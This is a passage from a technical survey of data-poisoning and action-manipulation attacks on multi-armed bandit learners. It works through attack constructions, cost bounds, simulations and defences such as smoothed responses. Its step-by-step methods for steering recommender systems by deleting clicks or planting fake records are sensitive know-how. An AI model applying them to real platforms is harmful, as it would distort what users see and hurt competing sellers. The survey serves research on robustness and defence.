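One step of the proof is doubtful. Liu and Shroff reuse the argument for an attacker who always subtracts the same amount, which relies on a logarithmic regret bound that assumes fixed averages. But ACE's alterations change over time, and the margin by which the rival trails shrinks as the attacker's intervals narrow. Consider a rough calculation for the 2018 version of UCB. After a large number $n$ of plays of a better rival, its recorded average trails the target's by about $2\beta(n)$, or roughly $4\sigma\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, while its bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$. The learner keeps returning to the rival until the bonus no longer exceeds the gap, when $n$ reaches about $t^{9/16}$. That is still a vanishing share of the rounds, so the attack succeeds,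 but the attacker's total alteration would grow like a power of $T$ rather than like $\ln T$.

A margin that does not shrink avoids the problem. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant of ACE that subtracts twice a better rival's estimated lead over the target, so that the rival appears worse than the target by at least as much as it is truly better.

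They also give a much simpler attack for rewards between 0 and 1, in which the attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner chooses anything but the target. On a news site, he would delete every click on every other article. He doesn't need to estimate anything, and every reward he reports is within the possible range. The other options now average exactly 0 and the target keeps its true average $\mu_K$, so a learner with the usual logarithmic regret bound chooses the other options at most $(K-1)\ln T/\mu_K^2$ times in total, up to a constant factor.

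Suppose a million visitors are each shown one of two articles, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker's target is the second. UCB1's bound allows fewer than 700 showings of the better article, on which the attacker would delete about 420 clicks. If the target's click rate were 0.04, the bound would allow about 100 times as many showings. The attack requires few deletions only when the target has a reasonable reward of its own.

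Liu and Shroff tested ACE in simulations with two arms, normally distributed rewards and 100,000 rounds, repeated 100 times. Under attack, epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling all played the worse arm in nearly all rounds. ACE altered the rewards slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' tailored attack on epsilon-greedy, and much more than their tailored attack on UCB. Controlling Thompson sampling, which the 2018 work had left as an open problem, took less total alteration than controlling UCB. Liu and Shroff attribute this to how quickly Thompson sampling settles on the arm that looks best, while UCB keeps going back to the others.

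### Editing a stored log

The same paper treats an offline attacker, who edits the log of a website that updates its selection rule every night. He can change any of the $T$ recorded rewards, and he wants the learner to pick the target in the next round with high probability. Liu and Shroff write this as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(I_{T+1}=K)\ge 1-\delta.$$

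The cost here is a sum of squares, so it penalises a few large changes more than many small ones.

The constraint depends on the learner's rule, so this attacker must know that rule. For epsilon-greedy, the target's recorded average must exceed all the others by a small margin. For UCB, the same must hold for the average plus the bonus. Both conditions are linear in the alterations, so standard software solves the problem quickly. Thompson sampling is harder because the probability of picking the target has no simple formula. Liu and Shroff use a stricter condition instead. They add up, over all rivals, the chance that the rival's draw beats the target's, and require the sum to be at most $\delta$.

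When a learner has hardly explored the target arm, an attacker editing the finished log does best to raise the target's few rewards by a lot and lower the other arm's rewards slightly. The target's average depends on only a few records, so he can raise it with a few edits. An online attacker avoids raising the target's rewards because he would have to keep doing so for ever. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner has a log of 1,000 rounds, with 995 rewards averaging 0.5 from the better arm and five averaging 0 from the target. The smallest alterations that close the gap, measured by the square root of their sum of squares, add 0.4975 to each of the target's rewards and subtract 0.0025 from each of the others. If the rewards have noise of 0.1, these alterations are about 7 percent of the size of the original rewards by the same measure. Lowering only the better arm's rewards would bring the figure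 to 98 percent.

Liu and Shroff ran simulations with five arms and 1,000 rounds. They set the target arm's average reward to 0 and drew the other arms' averages at random between 0 and 1. Every attack met its condition in all 1,000 trials. By the same measure, the alterations stayed below 10 percent of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 2 percent for UCB and 5 percent for Thompson sampling.

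UCB's figure is low even though UCB needed the most reward alteration of the three in the online attack. The low figure is probably due to how UCB chooses. It always plays the arm with the highest total of average and bonus, and playing an arm lowers its bonus, so the totals stay close together and even a poor arm is never far from being next. The offline attack only has to control the next choice, so its success is a poor guide to how long the learner would stay with the target. On a site that follows a fixed rule between updates, one choice can last a whole day. But by the next night the log may hold thousands of true rewards for the target, and the attacker can no longer raise its average much by changing five records.

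### Learners built for adversarial rewards

ACE's theorem assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward. Ma and Zhou proved that Exp3 and its relatives, which work without that assumption, are also vulnerable to attack.

They work with losses between 0 and 1, where a loss is 1 minus the reward, so 1 is the worst outcome. The environment fixes the losses $L_t(i)$ before play begins, in any pattern, and the learner guarantees regret of at most $MT^\alpha$ for some constants $M$ and $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. For Exp3, $\alpha$ is ½. The attacker must keep the altered losses between 0 and 1.

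He follows a template, a rule set before the first round that gives the loss to report for each arm. In the easier case, the target's loss always stays at least $\rho$ below the maximum, and the template is

$$\tilde L_t(i)=\begin{cases}L_t(i)&\text{if } i \text{ is the target},\\ 1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the attack from Rangi and colleagues, stated in losses instead of rewards. In their version, the attacker sets the reward of every arm except the target to 0. With losses, the attacker still doesn't need to know the values in advance, because he passes on the target's loss as it arrives and overwrites the losses of the other arms.

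As with the oracle attack, the learner's guarantee applies to the altered feedback, in which each play of another arm now adds at least $\rho$ to the regret. The expected number $N$ of such plays therefore satisfies

$$N\le \frac{MT^\alpha}{\rho}.$$

The attacker changes a loss only in those rounds, and by at most 1, so the same expression bounds the total change he makes. The proof uses only one property of the learner, its regret bound.

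This argument fails if the target's true loss can be 1, since the attacker cannot make the other arms look any worse than that. He then has to lower the target's loss as well, which means altering the feedback in nearly every round. Ma and Zhou's solution is to shrink this reduction over time. In round $t$ the attacker reports a loss of at most $1-t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$ for the target, where $\epsilon$ is a number he chooses between 0 and $1-\alpha$. The idea of a shrinking margin comes from an earlier paper, *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021), which used it to lead several low-regret players to a chosen combination of actions when the payoffs for that combination already lay at the edge of the permitted range.

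A larger $\epsilon$ keeps the learner closer to the target but raises the attacker's cost of improving the target's loss. The margin is smallest in the last round, at $T^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$, so each play of another arm adds at least that much to the recorded regret. Dividing the guarantee $MT^\alpha$ by this margin shows that the learner strays from the target at most $MT^{1-\epsilon}$ times. The cost of improving the target's loss is at most the sum of all the margins, about $T^{\alpha+\epsilon}/(\alpha+\epsilon)$. The exponents $1-\epsilon$ and $\alpha+\epsilon$ are equal at $\epsilon=(1-\alpha)/2$, where the total cost is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$.

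For Exp3 this is $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ in the easier case. Over a million rounds, these are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The attacker does not need to know which case he faces. If the target's loss comes within $\rho$ of the maximum in only $\tau$ rounds, the general template exceeds the bound for the easier case by at most $\tau$ plus a constant. But he needs to know $\alpha$, or an upper limit on it, to set the margin.

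### When low regret allows the worse arm

Restoring such a learner's low regret on the true losses would defend it in a bandit problem with fixed averages, because a learner that keeps playing a worse arm loses the same amount each time and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. This defence is not enough when losses can follow any pattern, as Ma and Zhou show with a two-arm example. In every round, the first arm has a loss of $1-1/\sqrt T$ and the second a loss of 1.

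If two arms have losses of 0.999 and 1 in each of a million rounds, a learner that always plays the second arm has a regret of 1,000. Exp3's regret bound for two arms is about 3,100 over that many rounds. So a learner could meet the standard guarantee on the true losses and still play the second arm every time, as an attacker who favours that arm wants.

The owner of this learner loses very little, because the arms differ by only 0.001 per round. The example matters more for whoever depends on the first arm, such as a seller whose slightly better product the site never shows. By definition, an attacker cannot inflict large losses on a learner whose regret on the true rewards is low.

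### A better learner is cheaper to control

In Ma and Zhou's bounds, a smaller $\alpha$ means that the learner plays the target more often and the attacker changes the feedback less in total. Exp3's bound improved from order $T^{2/3}$ in 1995 to order $T^{1/2}$ in 2002. Ignoring constants, this improvement would make the total change needed to control the learner by this method about ten times smaller over a million rounds.

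*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that this is not limited to one template. Its argument uses two arms with no noise. Arm A always gives a reward of 1/4. Arm B gives 1/8 in one world and 3/8 in another, and the learner is not told which world it is in.

1. In the first world nobody alters anything, and the learner guarantees a regret of at most $R$. Each play of B loses 1/8, so the learner plays B at most $8R$ times.
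2. In the second world an attacker takes 1/4 off B's reward each time the learner plays it. B again seems to pay 1/8.
3. The learner receives the same rewards as in the first world, so it again plays B at most $8R$ times. The attacker's total alteration is at most $2R$.
4. But B is now the better arm, and the learner loses 1/8 in every other round. If $R$ is at most $T/16$, it plays A in at least half of the rounds and loses at least $T/16$.

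Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) state in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that if a learner has regret $R_T$ without an attack, some attack with a total alteration of order $R_T$ makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$. They also derive a limit on guarantees that hold both with and without an attack. Suppose a learner is guaranteed regret of order $T^\alpha+C^\beta$ when the total alteration is $C$. At $C=T^\alpha$ some attack causes linear regret, so $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. If the learner's regret without an attack is of order $\sqrt T$, for example, the term for damage from an attack must grow at least as fast as $C^2$. Designers who want more protection therefore have to accept more regret when nobody attacks.

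The argument that low regret limits the attack cost also applies to other kinds of learner. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) applies it to systems that learn to order search results. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to $m$ agents that learn at the same time. If each agent has regret of at most $R$ and every departure from the target behaviour appears at least $\eta$ worse, the attack cost is at most $m^2R/\eta$.

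### The experiments on Exp3 and a robust variant

Ma and Zhou ran Exp3 with two arms for between 1,000 and a million rounds, ten times each. In the easier case, the target arm had a constant loss of 0.5 and the other arm a loss of 0. Without an attack, Exp3 chose the target in 1.5 percent of a million rounds. Under attack, the share was 81.5 percent after 1,000 rounds and 98.5 percent after a million.

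The attack cost was 185 for the shortest runs and 14,500 for the longest. It roughly quadrupled between 100,000 and a million rounds. That is somewhat faster than growth like $\sqrt T$, which would give a factor of 3.2, but far slower than the tenfold increase in rounds. The learner chose the arm that looked worse about 14,500 times in a million both with and without the attack, which changed only which arm looked worse.

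In the harder case, the target arm always had a loss of 1 and the other arm a loss of 0. According to the theory, the attacker alters the losses least in total when $\epsilon=0.25$, and this held among the three values that Ma and Zhou tried. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.4 increased the target's share of choices after a million rounds from 92.4 to 98.1 percent, but required a larger total change.

They also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that Yang and colleagues published in 2020 to withstand altered rewards. Its designer must estimate the total alteration in advance, and its regret bound rises with that estimate. The table gives the results for a million rounds, with $\epsilon=0.25$ in the harder case.

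| Learner | Alteration it expects | Target chosen, easier case | Attack cost | Target chosen, harder case | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb | 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb | 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Ma and Zhou conclude that ExpRb is more robust than Exp3 but fails to stop the attack. The second row supports that conclusion. In every row, though, the attacker altered more than the learner had been set up to withstand, so the experiment does not contradict ExpRb's guarantee. The attacker also seems to have had little control in the last row. In the harder case, the learner chose the target only about half the time, even though the attacker altered the feedback by more than half a unit per round. ExpRb loses its low regret when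 it is set up to withstand a large alteration, so these results fit the general pattern that slower learners are harder to steer.

### How much alteration is necessary

The results so far are upper limits on how much an attacker must alter the feedback, and a better attack might alter it less. Ma and Zhou therefore looked for a lower limit that applies to any attacker who does not know the learner's algorithm. Such an attacker needs a method that works on every learner with regret of order $T^\alpha$, so they only had to find one of these learners that no method can control without altering the feedback a lot.

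They chose a slow version of Exp3 and gave it two arms, a better one whose true loss is always 0 and a target whose loss is 0.5. After each play, the learner multiplies the chosen arm's weight by $\exp(-\eta\ell/p)$, where $\ell$ is the reported loss, $p$ is the probability with which it chose the arm, and $\eta$ is its learning rate, here of order $T^{-\alpha}$. They proved that the better arm's expected probability falls in each round by at most $\eta$ times the expected loss the attacker adds to it. That probability starts at ½ and has to come close to 0 for the attack to succeed, so the attacker must add an expected total loss of about $1/(2\eta)$ or more, which is of order $T^\alpha$.

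According to Section 5 of the paper, the attack's upper bound matches this lower bound in the easier case, where both are of order $T^\alpha$. In the general case, the upper bound on the total change to the feedback is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, and Ma and Zhou describe closing the gap as an open problem. For Exp3's usual rate, the gap is between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{3/4}$. The abstract omits this distinction when it says that the lower bound "matches the upper bound achieved by our attack" and calls the attack asymptotically optimal.

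Rangi and colleagues found that when rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who must be able to control every learner with logarithmic regret has to alter rewards by a total of at least order $\ln T$. They proved that under this restriction UCB eventually plays every arm at least $\ln(t/2)$ times by round $t$, even if an opponent chooses all the rewards, because a neglected arm's bonus grows until it outweighs any average in that range. If the total alteration grows more slowly than $\ln T$, it is too small to distort any arm's average for long, and UCB's regret stays low. Setting the rivals' rewards to 0 controls every such learner with a total alteration of order $\ln T$. Zuo's attack on UCB needs only order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ because it may report rewards of any size.

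Liu and Shroff write that there is "no robust bandit algorithm that can be immune" to their attack, which is more than their theorem proves. The theorem covers learners whose regret is of order $\ln T$, and they add that it extends to regret bounds that hold for all bandit problems at once, which are typically of order $\sqrt T$. It does not cover learners whose regret grows in proportion to $T$. One such learner always picks arms at random, and it is immune because it ignores its feedback. Another is epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate.

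## From 2020: how the way a learner explores sets the attacker's cost

A learner that picks arms at random and epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate both keep trying every arm, whatever rewards they receive. UCB, by contrast, returns to an arm with a poor average only when the arm's bonus outweighs that average, which the attacker can alter. In 2020 Zuo worked out how little an attacker who does not know the horizon needs to alter the rewards to exploit this, and proved that no attacker can do much better. A revised version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, appeared in 2024 and added Thompson sampling and a defence.

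### A few large alterations against UCB

Suppose the learner has played a rival $n$ times and the attacker wants to keep it away from that arm until round $T$. By then the rival's bonus will have grown to $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, so its recorded average has to trail the target's by at least that much. If the rival's true lead is $g$, and chance plays no part, the alterations must add up to

$$n\left(g+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right)=ng+3\sigma\sqrt{n\ln T}.$$

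Both terms grow with $n$, so their total is smallest if the attacker acts after the rival's first play. With noise of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 and a million rounds, the total is 1.2 after one play and 21 after a hundred. An attacker who knows $T$ can therefore make one large alteration per rival, with a little extra to allow for chance, and then do nothing for the rest of the run.

If he does not know $T$, any fixed gap will eventually be too small, because $\ln t$ grows without limit. Zuo's attacker widens the gap each time the learner comes back. After the $n$th play of rival $i$, he makes the smallest alteration that gives

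$$\hat\mu_i\le\hat\mu_K-2\beta(N_K)-3\sigma e^n.$$

The term with $\beta$ is the same allowance for chance as in the 2018 attack on UCB, which used a fixed margin where this one has $3\sigma e^n$. With high probability, the rival's average then stays at least $3\sigma e^n$ below the target's until the learner plays the rival again. That can happen in round $t$ only if

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}>3\sigma e^n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln t>n\,e^{2n}.$$

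After one play, the learner stays away until at least round 1,600. After two plays, it stays away until about round $10^{47}$.

Zuo states a looser limit that is easier to use in the proof. By round $t$, the learner has played each rival at most $\frac12\ln\ln t$ times, rounded up. That is two plays whether $t$ is a million or a trillion. In the 2020 version, the margin grew like $1.1^n$ instead of $e^n$, and the limit for a million rounds was 14 plays.

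The attacker's last gap for each rival is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$, and he has to maintain it over very few plays. Apart from factors of $\ln\ln T$, the attack cost is therefore of order

$$K\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}+\sum_{i<K}g_i.$$

In the 2018 attack with a margin of order $\sigma$, both the noise and the leads were multiplied by $\ln T$. For a million rounds, $\ln T$ is 13.8 and its square root is 3.7. For a trillion rounds, they are 27.6 and 5.3. Making the run a million times longer therefore doubles a cost that grows like $\ln T$, but adds only about 40 percent to one that grows like $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

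### How little any attacker could manage with

Zuo's lower bound for UCB covers two arms with normally distributed rewards, where the target arm's average reward is lower by $g$. If the alterations total less than about $g+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$ and the run is long enough, then with probability 0.9 the learner plays the better arm in more than one round in 26. The attack fails because this share does not shrink to zero as the run gets longer.

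The proof looks at the last round in which the learner plays the target. If the attack is working, this round falls in the second half of the run. The target's average plus bonus must then exceed the better arm's. After so many plays the target has almost no bonus left, while the better arm, with $n$ plays, has a bonus of about $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ and a true lead of $g$. To make up for both, the attacker again has to change rewards by a total of about $ng+3\sigma\sqrt{n\ln T}$, which is smallest at $n=1$. He may need less if the better arm's few true rewards happen to be low, and the proof allows for this by reducing the constant from 3 to 0.22. Raising the target's rewards instead would not help him, because he would have to raise them over many more plays.

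The lower bound grows at the same rate as the amount by which Zuo's attack alters the rewards, but it is considerably smaller. With noise and a lead of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is 0.18, while the attack altered the rewards by 1.3 in simulation.

The minimum is higher for epsilon-greedy. Suppose a learner with two arms explores in round $t$ with probability $2c/t$, so it draws the better arm at random with probability $c/t$. Over $T$ rounds, this exploration produces about $c\ln T$ plays of the better arm, and with high probability at least half that many. The attacker cannot prevent any of these plays, because the exploration schedule does not depend on rewards.

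In the last exploitation round in which the learner plays the target, the target must have the higher recorded average, even though the better arm has a true mean higher by $g$ and at least $\frac12c\ln T$ rewards in its record. The alterations must therefore lower each of those rewards by about $g$ on average. After allowing for noise, Zuo obtains a minimum total alteration of $cg\ln T/6$. If the attacker alters less than this in a long run, the learner plays the better arm in more than a quarter of the rounds with probability 0.8. The 2018 attack on epsilon-greedy also requires alterations totalling order $g\ln T$ in the long run, so a better attack could reduce only the constant factor.

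Both lower bounds apply even to an attacker who knows the horizon. Zuo's attack on UCB doesn't require knowing it, and Zuo suggests that this may explain the remaining factor of $\ln\ln T$.

### Thompson sampling

The version of Thompson sampling that Zuo attacks draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance $1/n$ after $n$ plays of that arm, and picks the arm with the highest value. The version for clicks uses Beta distributions instead.

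A random draw can in principle bring back any arm, however bad its record. But the tails of a normal distribution are thin. If a rival trails a much-played target by $G$ after $n$ plays, the chance that its draw wins is roughly $e^{-nG^2/2}$. Over $T$ rounds the attacker can expect less than one return if

$$T e^{-nG^2/2}<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad G>\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

After one play, with a million rounds ahead, this gap is 5.3. The attacker again needs a gap of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$, this time because of the shape of the normal curve.

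Zuo's attack uses a margin of $4e^n$ plus a constant that depends on the number of arms and the acceptable probability of failure. It keeps the limit of $\frac12\ln\ln t$ plays, rounded up, and the attack cost is of order $K\sqrt{\ln T}$ plus terms that do not grow with $T$. The noise $\sigma$ no longer multiplies the square root, because this version of Thompson sampling sets the spread of its draws regardless of how noisy the rewards are.

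An attacker who alters the rewards by a total of less than $g+0.1\sqrt{\ln T}$ fails here too. In the first half of a long run, the learner still picks the better arm often enough to collect at least $T^{0.8}$ rewards from it. The attacker's changes are too small to move the average of that many rewards by much. From then on, the learner picks the better arm with a probability above 0.4 in each round, and with a probability of about 0.8 it plays that arm in more than a tenth of all rounds.

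Zuo simulated the attacks with two arms and a million rounds. In every trial of the new attacks, the learner played the better arm at most twice. The table gives the attack costs for the smallest and largest values of noise and lead.

| Noise | Lead of the better arm | 2018 attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
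| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

The comparison probably overstates the new attack's advantage. Zuo does not report the margin used for the 2018 attack, but that attack's cost rises by 224 when the lead rises by 1.9, which implies about 118 plays of the better arm. A margin about as large as the noise would produce that many plays. Jun and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who knows the horizon should choose a larger margin.

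### Exploration that the attacker can switch off

In the 2020 version, Zuo wrote that UCB was "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. The later result on Thompson sampling complicates this, because Thompson sampling is also randomised but its attack cost grows at the same rate as UCB's. The difference in cost comes from whether a rule's exploration depends on past rewards. UCB and Thompson sampling almost stop trying an arm once its record is bad enough, so the attacker can switch off their exploration by altering a few early rewards. Epsilon-greedy explores on a schedule regardless of past rewards, so the attacker has to offset the true reward from every scheduled trial of a better arm.

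The attacker needs a smaller gap to stop UCB from exploring a rival that has already been played more often. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that if a rival with $N$ recorded rewards trails the target by $3\sigma d$ plus an allowance for chance, UCB is unlikely to pick it again before round $e^{Nd^2}$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $d=1$, a gap of 0.3 plus the allowance would make UCB unlikely to pick a rival with 14 recorded rewards again before round one million.

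This matters when rewards have limits, a case that Zuo's attack does not cover. With noise of 0.1 and a million rounds, UCB's bonus after one play reaches 1.1. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, two averages can differ by at most 1. Even if the target always gave a reward of 1 and the attacker reported a 0 for the rival, the learner would try the rival again by about round 70,000. Rangi and colleagues found a minimum of order $\ln T$ under this restriction.

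The difference between rates is also a poor guide to any one system, because the constants can outweigh it. The minimum attack cost for epsilon-greedy is proportional to $c$, which the learner's designer chooses, and in the earlier worked example a larger $c$ raised the attack cost nearly 300-fold. For small $c$ and a small lead, epsilon-greedy can have a lower attack cost than UCB.

The ranking can reverse if the attacker instead plants fake records before the learner starts. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues count how many records this takes when the target's true average is near the bottom of the reward range. UCB requires on the order of $T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$ records. For epsilon-greedy, on the order of $\sqrt{TK\ln T}$ is enough if its exploration probability shrinks like $1/t$. With two arms and a million rounds, that is about 30,000 records for UCB and 5,300 for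 epsilon-greedy, ignoring constants.

In this setting, the attacker can raise the target's average by only a small amount $\rho$. To keep UCB from choosing a rival, he must plant enough records to shrink the rival's bonus below $\rho$, which takes a number of records proportional to $1/\rho^2$. Against epsilon-greedy, he lets the scheduled trials go ahead and only has to outweigh the few true rewards they produce, so a number proportional to $1/\rho$ is enough. Unlike the UCB analysis, the one for epsilon-greedy assumes that the attacker writes the entire starting log.

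### Smoothed responses as a defence

When a learner is forced to explore, the attacker has to alter the feedback from each trial of the option he wants it to avoid, but he needs few changes if those trials become rare. Suppose he wants a learner to favor the worse of two articles, which have click rates of 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 visitors. If epsilon-greedy explores with probability $2/t$ at visitor $t$, it shows the better article at random about 12 times, and he has to delete about 6 clicks. If the learner instead showed the apparently worse article to 5 percent of visitors throughout, he would have to delete about 2,500.

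The first defence in Zuo's revised paper, the smoothed myopic response, is a rule of this second kind. The learner plays the arm with the best average most of the time and each of the other arms with a constant probability $\rho$. This is epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate of $K\rho$, but Zuo judges it by a new standard.

Since no learner can combine low regret in normal operation with low regret under every inexpensive attack, Zuo asks what share of the best arm's total reward the learner still earns. This share is the competitive ratio. The learner achieves a ratio of $1-s$ if its true reward is at least

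$$(1-s)\,T\mu^*-o(T).$$

Zuo proved that for any $s>0$ the learner can achieve this by making $\rho$ small enough, provided that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker's total alteration $C$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

After $t$ rounds, the learner has almost certainly played every arm at least $\rho t/2$ times, so the attacker can shift an arm's average by at most $2C/(\rho t)$. Once $t$ is well above $C/(\rho\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and another, this shift is too small to hide the gap. The learner then plays the best arm in every round except those it sets aside for exploration.

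Zuo tested the rule with click rates of 0.5 and 0.2, 100,000 rounds and an attacker who could delete 1,000 clicks. The attacker deleted every click on the better arm until the deletions ran out. A learner that explored more found the better arm sooner but missed more clicks afterwards.

| Exploration probability $\rho$ | Rounds until the learner returns to the better arm | Clicks lost in 100,000 rounds | Share of clicks lost per round afterwards |
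|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67,000 | 19,500 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 17,000 | 9,000 | 12% |

A learner that always played the better arm would collect 50,000 clicks. With $\rho=0.05$, an attacker who could delete 2,500 clicks instead of 1,000 would control the learner for the whole run. The theorem rules this out only in the long run, because it assumes his deletions become a vanishing share of the rounds. The protection also causes a loss when nobody attacks, shown in the last column, and that loss never ends.

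Zuo's other rule, the quantal response, comes from models of people who usually but not always choose the best option. The learner divides each arm's average by the highest average to get a ratio $\psi_i$, then picks arm $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\psi_i}$. A larger $\lambda$ means less exploration. Here exploration does depend on past rewards, but the attacker can't eliminate it, because every ratio lies between 0 and 1 and the learner therefore picks each arm with probability at least $1/(Ke^{\lambda})$.

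In Zuo's test problem, a learner with $\lambda=3$ would pick the better arm in 4.7 percent of rounds while the attacker holds that arm's recorded average at 0. After recovering, it would still pick the worse arm in 14 percent of rounds. A learner with a constant $\rho$ of 4.7 percent would use up the attacker's deletions just as quickly, and afterwards it would pick the worse arm only a third as often.

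Zuo proved that the quantal response can also achieve any competitive ratio below 1, but the guarantee is of little practical use. The proof uses $\lambda=2K/s$, which is 40 for two arms and a ratio of 90 percent. The guaranteed minimum probability of choosing an arm is then about $2\times10^{-18}$, so the learner might never retry a suppressed arm in a run of realistic length.

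## From 2020: attackers with limited access to the feedback

Most of the attackers described so far could intercept every reward and replace it before it reached the learner. On a news site, that takes access to the site's systems. An outsider might redirect a page, register false accounts or tamper with a file that the site downloads, but he cannot change the record of what real visitors did. From 2020, several groups worked out how much control an attacker keeps without some of these powers.

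### Swapping the action

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who can change the learner's action but can't alter the reward that the new action produces. After the learner picks an arm, the attacker may swap it for another, and the learner credits the resulting reward to the arm it picked. For example, a news site chooses article 1, the attacker makes the page load article 3, and the site records the visitor's response under article 1. Every reward is genuine, so no impossible values appear in the data. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of swaps.

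An attacker who knew the true averages would replace every rival with the worst arm. All the rivals would then seem to pay what the worst arm pays, and the target would look best unless it was itself the worst. Liu and Lai's attacker has to find the worst arm as he goes. He keeps his own record of which arm really produced each reward, and whenever the learner picks a rival, he substitutes the arm with the lowest value of

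$$\hat\mu_i^0-\beta(N_i^0),$$

where $\hat\mu_i^0$ is the average of the $N_i^0$ rewards that arm $i$ really produced, and $\beta$ is the allowance for chance from the 2018 attacks. This is UCB turned upside down. An arm with few observations might be very bad, so the attacker tries it, and in time he settles on the worst one. He can only experiment when the learner picks a rival, so he depends on the learner's exploration for his own.

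Against UCB, the number of swaps is of order $\ln T$, and the learner picks the target in all the other rounds. The bound on swaps also grows with the inverse square of the target's lead over the worst arm. Liu and Lai simulated ten arms with averages from 0.1 to 1.0, noise of 0.1 and ten million rounds. Their target averaged 0.2, just above the worst arm, and the attack made the learner pick it very often. For these values, the bound is about 27,000 swaps, or 0.3 percent of the rounds.

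If the target is the worst arm, swapping cannot make any other arm look worse than the target. Liu and Lai proved that an attacker limited to order $\ln T$ swaps then cannot reduce UCB's plays of the other arms below order $T^\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ below $9/(64K)$. This bound is weak, because with ten arms $\alpha$ is at most 0.014, and ten million raised to that power is about 1.25. Since $T^\alpha$ is a vanishing share of $T$, the theorem also leaves open whether more swaps could make the attack succeed.

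They also designed a version of UCB that limits the damage by exploring more at the start. It plays each arm $2A$ times before it begins to choose, where $A$ is an assumed upper limit on the number of swaps. Their test had ten arms and set $A$ to 3,000, so this phase took the first 60,000 of ten million rounds. An attacker with 2,000 swaps had almost no effect.

### Altering the first rounds without seeing the choices

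A learner that randomises can hide its choice from an attacker who has to act first. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that doesn't require knowing that choice. In each round, the attacker can set the reward of every arm to any value between 0 and 1 before the learner draws one. The attack cost is the number of rounds in which he changes any reward, even if the learner never sees the change.

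He acts only at the beginning, in two phases:

1. For $C_1$ rounds, he sets the reward of every arm to 0.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, he sets the target's reward to 1 and all the others to 0.

The first phase damages the target along with its rivals. Because all arms then look equally bad, the learner spreads its plays among them, and every rival collects many zeros. If the target looked good from the start, the learner would soon play the rivals only rarely, and each would have only a few false rewards and a large exploration bonus. The second phase repairs the target's average, and the learner moves to it.

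In the simulations, the better arm had an average of 0.9, the target had 0.8, and the run lasted 50,000 rounds. Against UCB, Xu and colleagues used 34 rounds for the first phase and 66 for the second. Their version of UCB adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln T/N_i}$, which does not grow as the run continues. In the first phase each arm receives 17 zeros, so the better arm's average plus bonus is 0.80 from then on. The target's average settles at 0.8, and its small remaining bonus is just enough to keep it ahead. The learner almost never returned to the better arm, although the attacker interfered in only 0.2 percent of the rounds.

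The same 100 rounds were enough against Thompson sampling, while epsilon-greedy took 300. In general, the attack cost is of order $K\ln T/\mu^2$ for UCB and Thompson sampling, where $\mu$ is the target's true average. For epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration probability $\varepsilon$, it is of order $T\varepsilon/\mu+K$, apart from logarithmic factors. The $T\varepsilon$ term arises because exploratory trials continue after the attacker has stopped, and the early zeros have to outweigh all the true rewards from these trials.

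Xu and colleagues also proved a broader result about learners that choose using only each arm's average and number of plays. For every such learner with low regret in normal operation, there is a problem in which an attacker can make the regret grow in proportion to $T$ by altering a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. They describe Exp3, which does not choose by averages, as robust in this setting.

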